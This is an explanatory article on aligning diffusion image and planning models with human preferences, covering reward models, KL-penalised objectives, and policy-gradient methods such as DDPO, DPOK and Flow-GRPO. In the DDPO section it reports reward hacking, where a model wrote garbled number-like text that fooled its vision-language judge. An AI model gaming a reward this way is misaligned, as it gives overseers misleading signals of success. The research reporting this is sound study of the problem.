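# Preference alignment of diffusion models: fine-tuning and conditioning methods

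## What is preference alignment of a diffusion model?

A diffusion model generates a sample by starting with random noise and repeatedly applying a learned denoising step. Diffusion is the dominant way to produce images and video from a text prompt, and researchers also use it to generate drug molecules, driving trajectories and robot actions. Preference alignment means adjusting a diffusion model after its ordinary training, or steering it while it runs, so that its outputs come closer to what people want or what a particular domain requires.

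The idea comes from language models. Developers of chatbots first train a network on a large body of text and then tune it on human judgements of its answers, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Similar work on diffusion models is newer, and there is much less of it. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024, since updated), reports that diffusion models accounted for 6.5% of alignment papers in January 2026, with language models making up the rest. It also reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3, a well-known image generator, tuned its large base models on human preferences.

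### From noise to a sample

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that most later work starts from. Training begins by ruining data. Take a clean sample $x_0$, say a photograph, and mix in a little Gaussian noise $\epsilon_t$ at each of $T$ steps:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t$$

Each $\alpha_t$ is a fixed number just below 1. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and let $\alpha_t$ fall from 0.9999 to 0.98. Because Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, the steps collapse into a single jump. Write $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to step $t$, and

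$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

With those settings, less than 1% of the photograph's original amplitude remains at the last step, so $x_T$ is practically pure noise. This forward process has no trainable parameters.

All the learning happens in the other direction. A neural network, the denoiser, receives the noisy sample and the step number and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction:

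$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

A training step takes little compute. It samples a photograph and a random $t$, computes $x_t$ directly, compares the predicted noise with the added noise, and adjusts the weights $\theta$.

Generation starts from fresh noise $x_T$ and runs the chain backwards, one step at a time:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - k_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad k_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

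Each step subtracts some of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a small amount of new noise $z$. Every step is therefore a random draw from a Gaussian whose mean the network sets. A text prompt or other condition $c$ is another input to the denoiser.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss is lowest when the denoiser predicts the mean of all the noise values that could have produced $x_t$, so even the best possible denoiser predicts only an average. When $x_t$ is nearly all noise, the clean image this implies is a blur of all the images compatible with $x_t$. The early denoising steps settle the overall layout, and the late ones fill in detail.

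*Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced flow matching, which replaces the noisy chain with a smooth path. In its simplest form, training mixes data and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network predicts the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$ instead of the noise. To generate a sample, a numerical solver starts from noise at $t = 1$ and follows the predicted velocity back to $t = 0$, usually without adding randomness. Lipman and colleagues proved that regressing on these single-example velocities gives the same gradients as regressing on the overall velocity field, which is intractable to compute. They also showed that the older diffusion paths are special cases of their framework. In common usage, "diffusion model" covers both diffusion and flow matching models.

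The sample $x_0$ is a list of numbers, so none of these equations is specific to pixels. In an image generator, the list holds pixel values or, more often, values in a compressed space that a second network decodes into pixels. In a diffusion planner, it holds the positions a vehicle or robot should pass through over the next few seconds. In a diffusion policy, it holds a short run of robot actions, and the condition $c$ is the robot's camera and sensor data. *Diffused Task-Agnostic Milestone Planner* (2023) builds a planner on the noising chain above, and *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) describes the same noise-predicting denoiser for robot control. An alignment method that involves only the denoiser and its loss can therefore be applied to motion with little change to the mathematics, although the reward comes from a different source and a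 bad sample has different consequences.

### What imitation leaves out

The noise loss measures only how well the model fits the training data, so a model that fitted perfectly would reproduce the data's faults as often as they occur in the data. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, list the results in image generators: the wrong number of objects, the wrong colours, blur and artefacts, stereotypes, and violent or explicit imagery that can appear even when nobody asked for it. In drug discovery, according to Liu and colleagues, pretrained models typically fail to produce molecules that bind strongly to their target and have sound structures. A planner trained on recordings of human driving has the same problem, because the recordings include tailgating and late braking, and the loss has no term that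 distinguishes them from careful driving.

Filtering the data would help with some of this, but the training objective also does not weigh errors the way people do. A sixth finger on a hand may barely lower the likelihood the model assigns to an image, but it ruins the picture for a person. Ho and colleagues found that most of the bits their model needs to encode an image exactly describe details no viewer can perceive. They also compared two versions of the training loss on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The version that bounds the data's likelihood gave slightly better likelihoods (3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75), but the simplified loss shown above gave far better pictures, with an FID of 3.17 against 13.51. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

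Most preference alignment relies on people's judgements, such as which of two pictures fits a prompt better. An alternative is to collect good examples and continue ordinary training on them, but someone has to produce those examples, which is often hard. Judging is easier, since people who can't paint can usually still tell which picture fits better.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair is two outputs for the same input, one of them marked as preferred. To turn a heap of such marks into something trainable, researchers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every output $x$ has a hidden score $r(c,x)$ and that the chance of people preferring $x^w$ to $x^l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

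$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A gap of 0 means an even split. A gap of 1 means 73% of judgements favour the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 2 means 88% do.

A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to give an output a single score. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l))$ over the collected pairs, which pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. The strength of the push is one minus the probability the model already gives to the human choice. It is 0.88 for a pair the model ranks the wrong way round by 2 points and 0.12 for a pair it ranks correctly by the same margin, so training concentrates on the mistakes. *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports that ImageReward, a well-known reward model for images, was trained on 137,000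 expert comparisons.

Pairwise comparisons are the most common form of feedback, but annotators can also rank several outputs at once or mark a single output as acceptable or not. Increasingly, another AI model does the annotating, which is cheaper but introduces that model's biases. Some rewards need no annotators, such as when a program counts the objects in a picture or measures how close a planned path comes to the nearest car.

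The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction. A reward model trained on pairs therefore has no natural zero, and its scores rank the outputs without showing whether any of them is good enough. The formula also gives each output a single score for all raters. If half the raters strongly prefer picture A and the other half strongly prefer picture B, the best fit gives both pictures the same score, which matches neither group's preference.

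### Expected reward minus a KL penalty

Given a reward, the obvious move is to train the model to produce whatever scores highest. Pushed to the end, this leaves a generator that makes one picture per prompt, and quite possibly a picture on which the reward model is simply wrong, since the reward model learned from ordinary samples and nobody checked its scores elsewhere. So developers keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the aligned model $\pi$ for moving away from it:

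$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[r(x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

The formula omits the prompt $c$ for brevity. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give the same distribution, and it grows as $\pi$ puts probability where the reference puts little. $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

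This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying the reference probability of each output by $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ and dividing by the total $Z$, so that everything sums to 1:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

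A small example shows what the formula does. Suppose that for some prompt the reference model can make only three pictures.

| Picture | Reference probability | Reward | Aligned, $\beta = 1$ | Aligned, $\beta = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

At $\beta = 1$ the weights are $0.7 \times 1$, $0.2 \times e$ and $0.1 \times e^2$, or 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. They add up to 1.98, and dividing each weight by that sum gives the fourth column. Halving $\beta$ doubles every exponent, which gives C most of the probability. The average reward rises from 0.40 under the reference model to 1.02 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.62 at $\beta = 0.5$, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.34 and then 1.21. The second step adds slightly less reward than the first (0.60 against 0.62) but more than twice as much divergence.

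Picture B is better than what the reference model usually makes, and its probability rises at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.5$, however, it falls slightly below its starting value because C takes up more of the probability. This is how a weak penalty reduces diversity. Lai and colleagues add that a small $\beta$ can make training unstable and encourages reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up but the quality it was meant to measure does not. A large $\beta$ avoids this but changes the model very little. Under this objective, alignment reweights what the pretrained model can already do, so a picture that the reference model never makes stays at probability zero for every $\beta$, however high its reward.

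### A probability that nobody can compute cheaply

The formula for $\pi^*$ is hard to apply directly to a diffusion model because the objective behind it depends on $\pi(x)$, the probability that the model produces the finished sample $x$, which a diffusion model does not provide. For a language model, this probability is easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words, all of which the network has already computed.

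The probability of one complete denoising path, from $x_T$ down to $x_0$, is no problem, since it is a product of Gaussians. But a great many paths can end at the same picture, and the probability of the picture is the sum over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0) = \int p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels and 1,000 steps, that is an integral over nearly 200 million variables. A deterministic flow avoids this integral because only one path leads to each sample. But one has to track how the flow stretches and squeezes space along the whole path, which Lai and colleagues describe as computationally intensive. Training would also require differentiating through the full path, which can make gradients vanish or explode.

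In practice, people estimate a sample's log-probability. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do this. The first adds up the log-probabilities of the steps the sampler took. It requires storing the whole path and only works with a sampler that injects noise, because without noise each step's Gaussian shrinks to a point. The second needs only the finished sample, so it works with any sampler. It adds fresh noise to the sample at random levels and measures how well the denoiser predicts that noise. The average error gives a lower bound on the log-probability, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

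Choi and colleagues varied the likelihood estimator, the training loss and the sampler separately on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and found that the estimator mattered most. Using the ELBO as the estimator, they raised the model's score on GenEval, a benchmark of whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for, from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU-hours. They report that this was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, an earlier method that scores whole sampling paths. The estimator mattered most across several rewards, but they tested only one base model. The results suggest that much of the difficulty in aligning diffusion models comes from estimating the likelihood, and rather little from the choice of reinforcement learning loss.

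Each family of alignment methods avoids having to compute the probability that a diffusion model generates a given sample, which is intractable. Policy-gradient methods treat each denoising step as a decision and use the probability of that step, which is known. If the reward is differentiable, developers can send its gradient back through the denoising steps without using probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and its diffusion version replaces the sample probabilities with differences in denoising error. Other methods leave the pretrained weights unchanged. They add a conditioning module (a network or embedding that feeds extra information, such as a user's tastes, into the denoiser) or use guidance, which changes the denoising direction during sampling.

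### Classifier-free guidance and low-rank adapters

Nearly all work on preference alignment uses classifier-free guidance, a technique from outside the field that strengthens the effect of a prompt. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) blanks out the prompt at random during training, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. The method then generates samples using the exaggerated prediction $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$. Raising $w$ makes the samples cleaner and closer to the prompt, but less varied.

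Low-rank adaptation reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. *LoRA* (2021) introduced it for language models. The method freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small correction $BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. A rank-8 correction to a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has about 16,000 trainable numbers, compared with about a million in the full matrix. As *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, $B$ usually starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins exactly at the reference model, and developers can add the finished correction to $W$ so that it adds no computation at run time.

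### Preferences and safety requirements

A preference ranks outputs by how much people like them, while a safety requirement rules some outputs out entirely. Lamba and colleagues classify methods along five axes, one of which is how far a method treats safety as an explicit constraint rather than as one more preference. The distinction can blur for an image generator, but not for a vehicle, because no amount of smooth driving makes up for hitting a pedestrian.

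The KL-regularised objective suits preferences, but it cannot rule out an output with any finite penalty. Its optimum multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, which is always positive for finite rewards, so the aligned model can still produce anything the reference model can, though low-reward outputs become rarer. Suppose that 1% of a planner's trajectories end in a collision, and that the reward is $-5$ for a collision and 0 otherwise. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal aligned planner still collides in about 7 trajectories out of 100,000, a 150-fold improvement. But a planner that draws a new trajectory ten times a second draws 36,000 an hour, and would choose a colliding one two or three times an hour. A larger penalty reduces this number but does not bring it to zero. And because the objective is an average, a small gain in comfort on thousands of ordinary trajectories can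 outweigh a rare crash.

Preference pairs have a related weakness. If both trajectories in a pair lead to collisions, a rater who must choose will still mark one as better, and the loss will raise that trajectory's score. Since the scores have no natural zero, the data doesn't record that both were unacceptable.

Developers can instead write the requirement as a constraint, for example by maximising comfort while keeping the collision probability below some limit. They can also give every collision a reward of minus infinity, which makes its probability zero at the optimum. Both methods depend on reliably recognising a collision in a planned trajectory, and training in practice only approaches the optimum. Developers therefore need to test the requirement separately, regardless of the average preference score. This takes many trials when failures are rare. For example, showing with 95% confidence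 that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials with no failures.

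## How can reinforcement learning retrain the denoising steps?

The simplest way to train a diffusion model on a reward is to keep the ordinary denoising loss and change how much each example counts. The model generates a batch of images, a reward function scores them, and the model trains on them with each image's loss multiplied by a weight that rises with its score. The updated model then generates the next batch. This method is called reward-weighted regression, and Peters and Schaal introduced it for robot control in 2007. The usual weight is $\exp(r/\beta)$, normalized so that the weights in a batch sum to 1. A cruder version trains only on the top tenth of each batch.

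The weight is the same exponential factor that turns the reference distribution into the optimum $\pi^*$. If training maximised the exact log-probability of the weighted images, the model would approximately maximise the expected reward within a limit on its KL divergence. But the denoising loss gives only a lower bound on the log-probability, and raising the bound for high-reward images need not raise their actual probability by the right amount. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that the procedure has no theoretical justification for diffusion models and optimises the reward only very approximately. They proposed denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) instead, and Flow-GRPO and its successors still use its view of denoising.

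### Denoising as a series of decisions

DDPO treats the generation of one image as a sequence of decisions, one at each denoising step. Reinforcement learning describes such a sequence as a Markov decision process, whose parts correspond to the parts of the denoising process as follows.

| Part of the decision process | In denoising |
| --- | --- |
| State | The prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current noisy sample $x_t$ |
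| Action | The next, slightly cleaner sample $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | The denoiser and its sampler, $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$ |
| Transition | The chosen $x_{t-1}$ becomes part of the next state |
| Reward | $r(x_0, c)$ after the last step, and 0 before it |

In these terms, reward-weighted regression plays a game with a single move, the whole picture, and the probability of that move is the intractable one. DDPO replaces it with 50 moves whose probabilities are easy to compute. (A robot policy has a second, outer decision process around this one, because each finished action changes what the robot observes next.)

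Each move has an exact probability because the standard sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ and a fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

The sampler has already computed everything on the right-hand side. The log-probability of a whole path is the sum over its steps, and the starting noise drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on the weights. This gives the policy gradient:

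$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right]$$

For a Gaussian, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is $(x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta)/\sigma_t^2$, and $x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta$ is the random noise that the sampler added at that step. The update therefore shifts each step's mean towards the noise that was added on paths that earned a high reward. The gradient never passes through the reward function, so the reward can come from any program that returns a number.

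Raw rewards make this estimate very noisy. If every image scores between 5 and 6, the formula makes all of them more likely, even though only the differences between scores are useful. Black and colleagues therefore subtracted a running mean for each prompt from the reward and divided the result by a running standard deviation. The normalised reward, or advantage $A$, is positive for images that score above their prompt's mean and negative for those that score below it.

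The formula also holds only for images from the current weights, so a batch would be good for one update. To get more out of a batch, DDPO multiplies each step's term by an importance weight, the ratio between the step's probability under the new weights and under the weights that generated it:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

The correction becomes unreliable when the two models differ too much. DDPO borrows a remedy from proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method, and maximises

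$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

If $A = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising $\rho_t$ from 1 to 1.2 increases the objective, but raising it further does not, so the gradient is zero beyond that point. Black and colleagues needed an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001, far smaller than is usual in reinforcement learning. They generated 256 images per round and made four updates on them.

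### What DDPO could optimise

Black and colleagues first trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022, to produce images that compress well. A user can't ask for this in a prompt, because captions rarely mention file size. The researchers fixed the resolution at 512 by 512 pixels and rewarded small JPEG files, with the names of 398 animals as prompts. The model learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what remained. When they rewarded large files instead, it added sharp edges and high-frequency noise.

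The reward for aesthetic quality came from a public predictor fitted to 176,000 human ratings. The model's outputs shifted from naturalistic images to artistic drawings, and its average score for the prompt "wolf" rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 queries to the reward function.

The last reward measured how well an image matched its prompt, without human labels. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image, and a text-similarity measure compared that description with the prompt. The prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The pretrained model never succeeded at some prompts, such as a dolphin riding a bike. Training on that prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, since no image would have earned a higher reward than the others. Training on all the prompts together improved the results for that prompt, and the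 improvement carried over to animals and activities outside the training set. Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like, which was unintended.

When the goal was smaller image files, larger image files or better aesthetics, DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression for the same number of reward queries. Reward-weighted regression may have been at a disadvantage because it generated 10,000 images per round, against DDPO's 256, and so trained on images from an older version of the model. Black and colleagues tested this by shortening its rounds, which improved its results up to a point and then worsened them. Its rewards stayed below DDPO's, so DDPO's advantage seems to come from using the exact probability of each denoising step.

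DDPO has no term that keeps the model near its starting point, and the model learned to earn rewards without following the prompt. When prompts asked for a specific number of animals, it learned to write text resembling the number in the image, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and LLaVA treated the images as correct. For their sample images, Black and colleagues manually chose the last checkpoint before the quality fell.

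### A penalty at every step

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed almost the same policy gradient at the same time and added a KL penalty. Ideally the penalty would compare the final images of the fine-tuned model with those of the reference model, but that again requires the intractable probability of a finished image. They proved that the sum of the divergences at the individual steps is an upper bound:

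$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_t \sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)\Big]$$

The divergence between paths is at least as large as the divergence between images, because an observer who sees the entire denoising path can tell the two models apart at least as well as one who sees only the final image. The path divergence equals the sum on the right because the path probabilities factor into steps, the shared starting noise cancels, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For Gaussians with equal variance, each term is $\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2$.

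The bound can be loose. For example, with one-dimensional samples and noise with a standard deviation of 1, a fine-tuned model could move each sample one unit to the right at one step and one unit back at the next. Its final samples would have the same distribution as the reference model's, so the true divergence would be 0, but the per-step divergences would sum to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. A penalty on the sum is therefore stricter than the penalty in the original objective, because it also discourages changes to the denoising path that leave the distribution of final images unchanged.

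The training procedure also only approximates the penalised objective. The weights affect the penalty at step $t$ directly, through the mean at that step, and indirectly, through the other steps that determine which noisy samples $x_t$ the model reaches. Fan and colleagues kept only the direct part of the gradient because the indirect part takes a lot of computation, and they report that this worked well.

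DPOK fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with low-rank adapters, using ImageReward as the reward and mostly training a separate model for each prompt. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 reward-weighted images from the original model. Both methods included a KL penalty. Eight raters preferred the reinforcement learning models for both prompt match and image quality. Without the penalty, the model trained on "a green colored rabbit" produced oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. Training one model on 104 prompts raised the average ImageReward score from 0.22 to 0.55, while the aesthetic score stayed about level (5.39 before, 5.43 after).

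The two teams disagreed about how much the KL penalty matters. Black and colleagues ran DDPO without it on the four main DPOK prompts, training one model for all four, and scored higher than Fan and colleagues had reported. The runs used different hyperparameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. For one prompt, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score was already dropping within 25,000 reward queries. Black and colleagues also cited evidence from language models that a KL penalty may achieve no more than stopping training early. Later experiments with Flow-GRPO gave clearer evidence.

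### Making a deterministic flow explore

Newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching, and their usual sampler is deterministic. It moves the sample from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$ by $x_s = x_t - (t-s)\,v_\theta(x_t, t)$, where $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity, so the starting noise determines every later step. The sampler therefore never produces two continuations of the same half-finished image, and training provides no information about which would be better. The importance weight $\rho_t$ also can't be computed, because a deterministic step has no Gaussian density.

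Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by replacing the deterministic sampler with a random one during training. The new sampler has the same marginals as the old, which means that at each time $t$ the whole population of samples has the same distribution, even though individual samples take different paths. Adding noise on its own would spread the population out. A compensating drift towards denser regions pulls it back together by the same amount:

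$$dx_t = \Big[v_t - \tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla \log p_t(x_t)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\, dw$$

Here $dw$ is random noise, $\sigma_t$ sets its strength, and $\nabla \log p_t$ points towards higher density. The proof uses the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how drift and noise change a probability density over time. With this drift, the two extra terms cancel, so the density is the same as in the original flow.

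The pretrained network already contains what the formula needs. Since $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and the velocity is $\epsilon - x_0$, the expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ gives the model's prediction of the noise, $\hat\epsilon$, and $\nabla \log p_t = -\hat\epsilon/t$. A training step of the sampler is therefore

$$x_s = x_t - (t-s)\Big(v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon\Big) + \sigma_t\sqrt{t-s}\;z$$

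where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise. In other words, the sampler removes a little more of the predicted noise than the deterministic one does and puts new noise in its place. Take a step from $t = 0.5$ to $s = 0.4$ with $\sigma_t = 0.7$. The deterministic step leaves noise with a weight of 0.40. The random step leaves 0.35 of the predicted noise and adds 0.22 of fresh noise. Independent noises add in squares, so the total is $\sqrt{0.35^2 + 0.22^2} \approx 0.41$, close to the right amount.

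Each step is now a Gaussian, so DDPO's methods apply. The KL penalty at each step also simplifies to a multiple of the squared difference between the two models' predicted velocities.

### Advantages from a group

Liu and colleagues computed advantages with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method developed for language models. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images (24 in their experiments), and each image's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. This avoids training a second network to predict the expected reward.

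Suppose four images receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their deviations from the mean of 0.5 are $-0.3$, $-0.1$, $0.1$ and $0.3$. The average squared deviation is 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.224. Dividing each deviation by this gives the advantages, $-1.34$, $-0.45$, $0.45$ and $1.34$. Training then makes every denoising step that produced the two better images more likely, and every step that produced the two worse ones less likely.

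Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would give the same advantages as four evenly spaced rewards with much larger gaps, so the method can amplify differences that are too small to be meaningful. If all the images score the same, as when a prompt is so hard that every attempt fails, every deviation is zero and the group provides no signal.

The clipped objective is the one from DDPO, averaged over the group and the steps, with the KL penalty subtracted. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Flow-GRPO averages the log-density over all the numbers in a sample before forming the ratio. This averaging helps to explain the tiny clip ranges in this field. In a sample of 50,000 numbers, an averaged ratio of 1.0001 corresponds to a ratio of about 150 without averaging.

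Generating images takes much of the training time. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium normally uses 40 steps, but Liu and colleagues used only 10 during training and went back to 40 afterwards. Ten-step images have blurred details and shifted colours, but this does little harm because the advantages depend only on how images in the same group compare. Using 10 steps made training more than four times as fast and reached the same final reward, while a further cut to 5 brought no consistent gain. Too little noise made the reward rise slowly, and far too much ruined the images, so they received no reward.

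### What Flow-GRPO achieved

On the GenEval benchmark, Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model had scored lowest.

| GenEval skill | Before | After Flow-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
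| Right attribute on right object | 0.52 | 0.86 |

In a second task, the model had to draw a sign with a given text. The reward was one minus the share of characters that would need correcting, with a minimum of zero. Training raised accuracy on 1,000 test prompts from 59% to 92%. In a third task, the reward was the score from PickScore, a model of human preferences, and training raised the average score from 21.72 to 23.31.

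The 95% GenEval result measures how well the method optimises a goal that a program can check, because the training prompts came from the benchmark's own templates (excluding the test prompts) and the reward followed its scoring rules. Some of the skill transferred. Accuracy rose from 64% to 90% on 20 kinds of object absent from training. After training on two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On a broader benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, its score for spatial relations in the image plane nearly doubled, from 0.29 to 0.54, but its texture score slipped from 0.734 to 0.724.

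Flow-GRPO also bears on the dispute over the KL penalty. Models trained with and without it both reached 95% on GenEval. Without it, a measure of image quality called DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 on general prompts, compared with 4.01 with the penalty. The penalised model took longer to train but reached the same reward with much better images, so the penalty did more than early stopping could. (When the reward was PickScore, quality held up without the penalty but the images converged on a single style.)

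Liu and colleagues also compared update rules, using the same number of images per group for each. Flow-GRPO beat DPO, reward-weighted regression and supervised fine-tuning on each group's best image. Reward-weighted regression did not improve during training, in line with what Black and colleagues had found two years earlier.

### Which steps deserve the credit?

Flow-GRPO gives every step of an image the same advantage. If the early steps set up a good composition and a late step ruins a face, training penalizes all of them equally. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization*, tried to measure how often this shared advantage is wrong for a given step. Over 400 prompts, they scored single steps with a preference model that can evaluate half-finished images, then compared those scores with the final reward. They found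 that 37% of the steps scored as better belonged to the image with the worse final reward, and 44% of the steps scored as worse belonged to the image with the better one.

Luo and colleagues describe this as about half of all steps, though it appears to be nearer 40% in their own figures. The measurement also relies on a model to estimate quality from noisy images, and they argue elsewhere in the paper that such estimates are biased. The problem is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

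GCPO groups consecutive steps into chunks and gives each chunk one importance weight, the geometric mean of its steps' weights. It sets the chunk boundaries according to how fast the sample is changing. Evening out the weights makes a wrongly credited step less likely to dominate an update, but GCPO does not identify which steps were good, because every chunk still receives the same final reward.

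The gains were modest. On the FLUX.1 Dev image generator, the score from HPSv3, the model of human preferences used as the training reward, rose from 13.80 before training to 14.90 with Flow-GRPO, 15.08 with the similar Dance-GRPO, and 15.24 with GCPO. GCPO with fixed chunks of four steps scored 15.08, the same as Dance-GRPO. A variant that trained more often on the fast-changing chunks reached 15.37 but sometimes damaged the structure of the image. In a user study with 40 prompts, people chose between Dance-GRPO and two GCPO variants, and they picked a GCPO variant 72.5% of the time. Random choices would have given 67%.

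Other successors address the same weakness by weighting denoising steps according to their time, as TempFlow-GRPO does, or by adding rewards for intermediate steps. Luo and colleagues regard a reliable judge of noisy images as the obvious solution, but training one would take many human preferences over noisy images, which nobody has collected.

### Reusing old samples

GRPO discards its images after each round, even when the model has produced a good image for a hard prompt. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the best denoising path from each group in a buffer, with at most one path per prompt. When that prompt comes up again, the model generates one fewer image and uses the stored one instead. The stored rewards shrink with age, so newer paths gradually replace older ones.

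The saved path came from an earlier version of the model, $p_{\text{off}}$, so its probabilities need correcting. Putting $p_{\text{off}}$ in the denominator of $\rho_t$ would correct them, but it would also change what the clipping measures. The clip is there to limit how far one round of updates moves the model, and $p_{\text{off}}$ may be many rounds old. Zhang and colleagues found that this approach clipped more than 40% of the reused samples, which then contributed nothing. They instead left $\rho_t$ alone and multiplied the objective for the whole path by a separate factor:

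$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{off}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

With this correction, the share of clipped samples fell to 11.8%.

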